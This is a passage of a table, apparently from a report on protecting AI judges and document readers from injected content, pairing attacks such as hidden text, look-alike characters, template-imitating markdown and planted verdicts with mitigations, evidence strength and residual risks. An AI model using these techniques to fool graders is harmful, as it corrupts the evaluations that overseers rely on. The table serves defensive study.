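| Hidden document text | Compare the extracted text with the page, or use only the recognized text | Weak: the mechanism is clear, but no study here measures detection or false alarms | Visible requests and manipulated figures |
| Look-alike characters | Search a normalized copy that maps look-alikes to standard letters | Moderate: exact for listed characters, with false alarms in some multilingual text | Unlisted look-alikes |
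| Markdown | Escape headings that imitate the template | Weak: no study here tests this on judges | Judges' preference for formatted answers |
| Scores that the judge only quotes | Read the verdict from a separate field | Moderate: a better parser helped judges greatly against an adaptive search, but no study here tests a separate field | Judges that believe the attacker and give the score themselves |
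| False verdicts in plain words | No cleaning step | Moderate: one judge resisted better when it reasoned before the verdict, but the attacks weren't adapted to it | Most of the risk in right-or-wrong grading |
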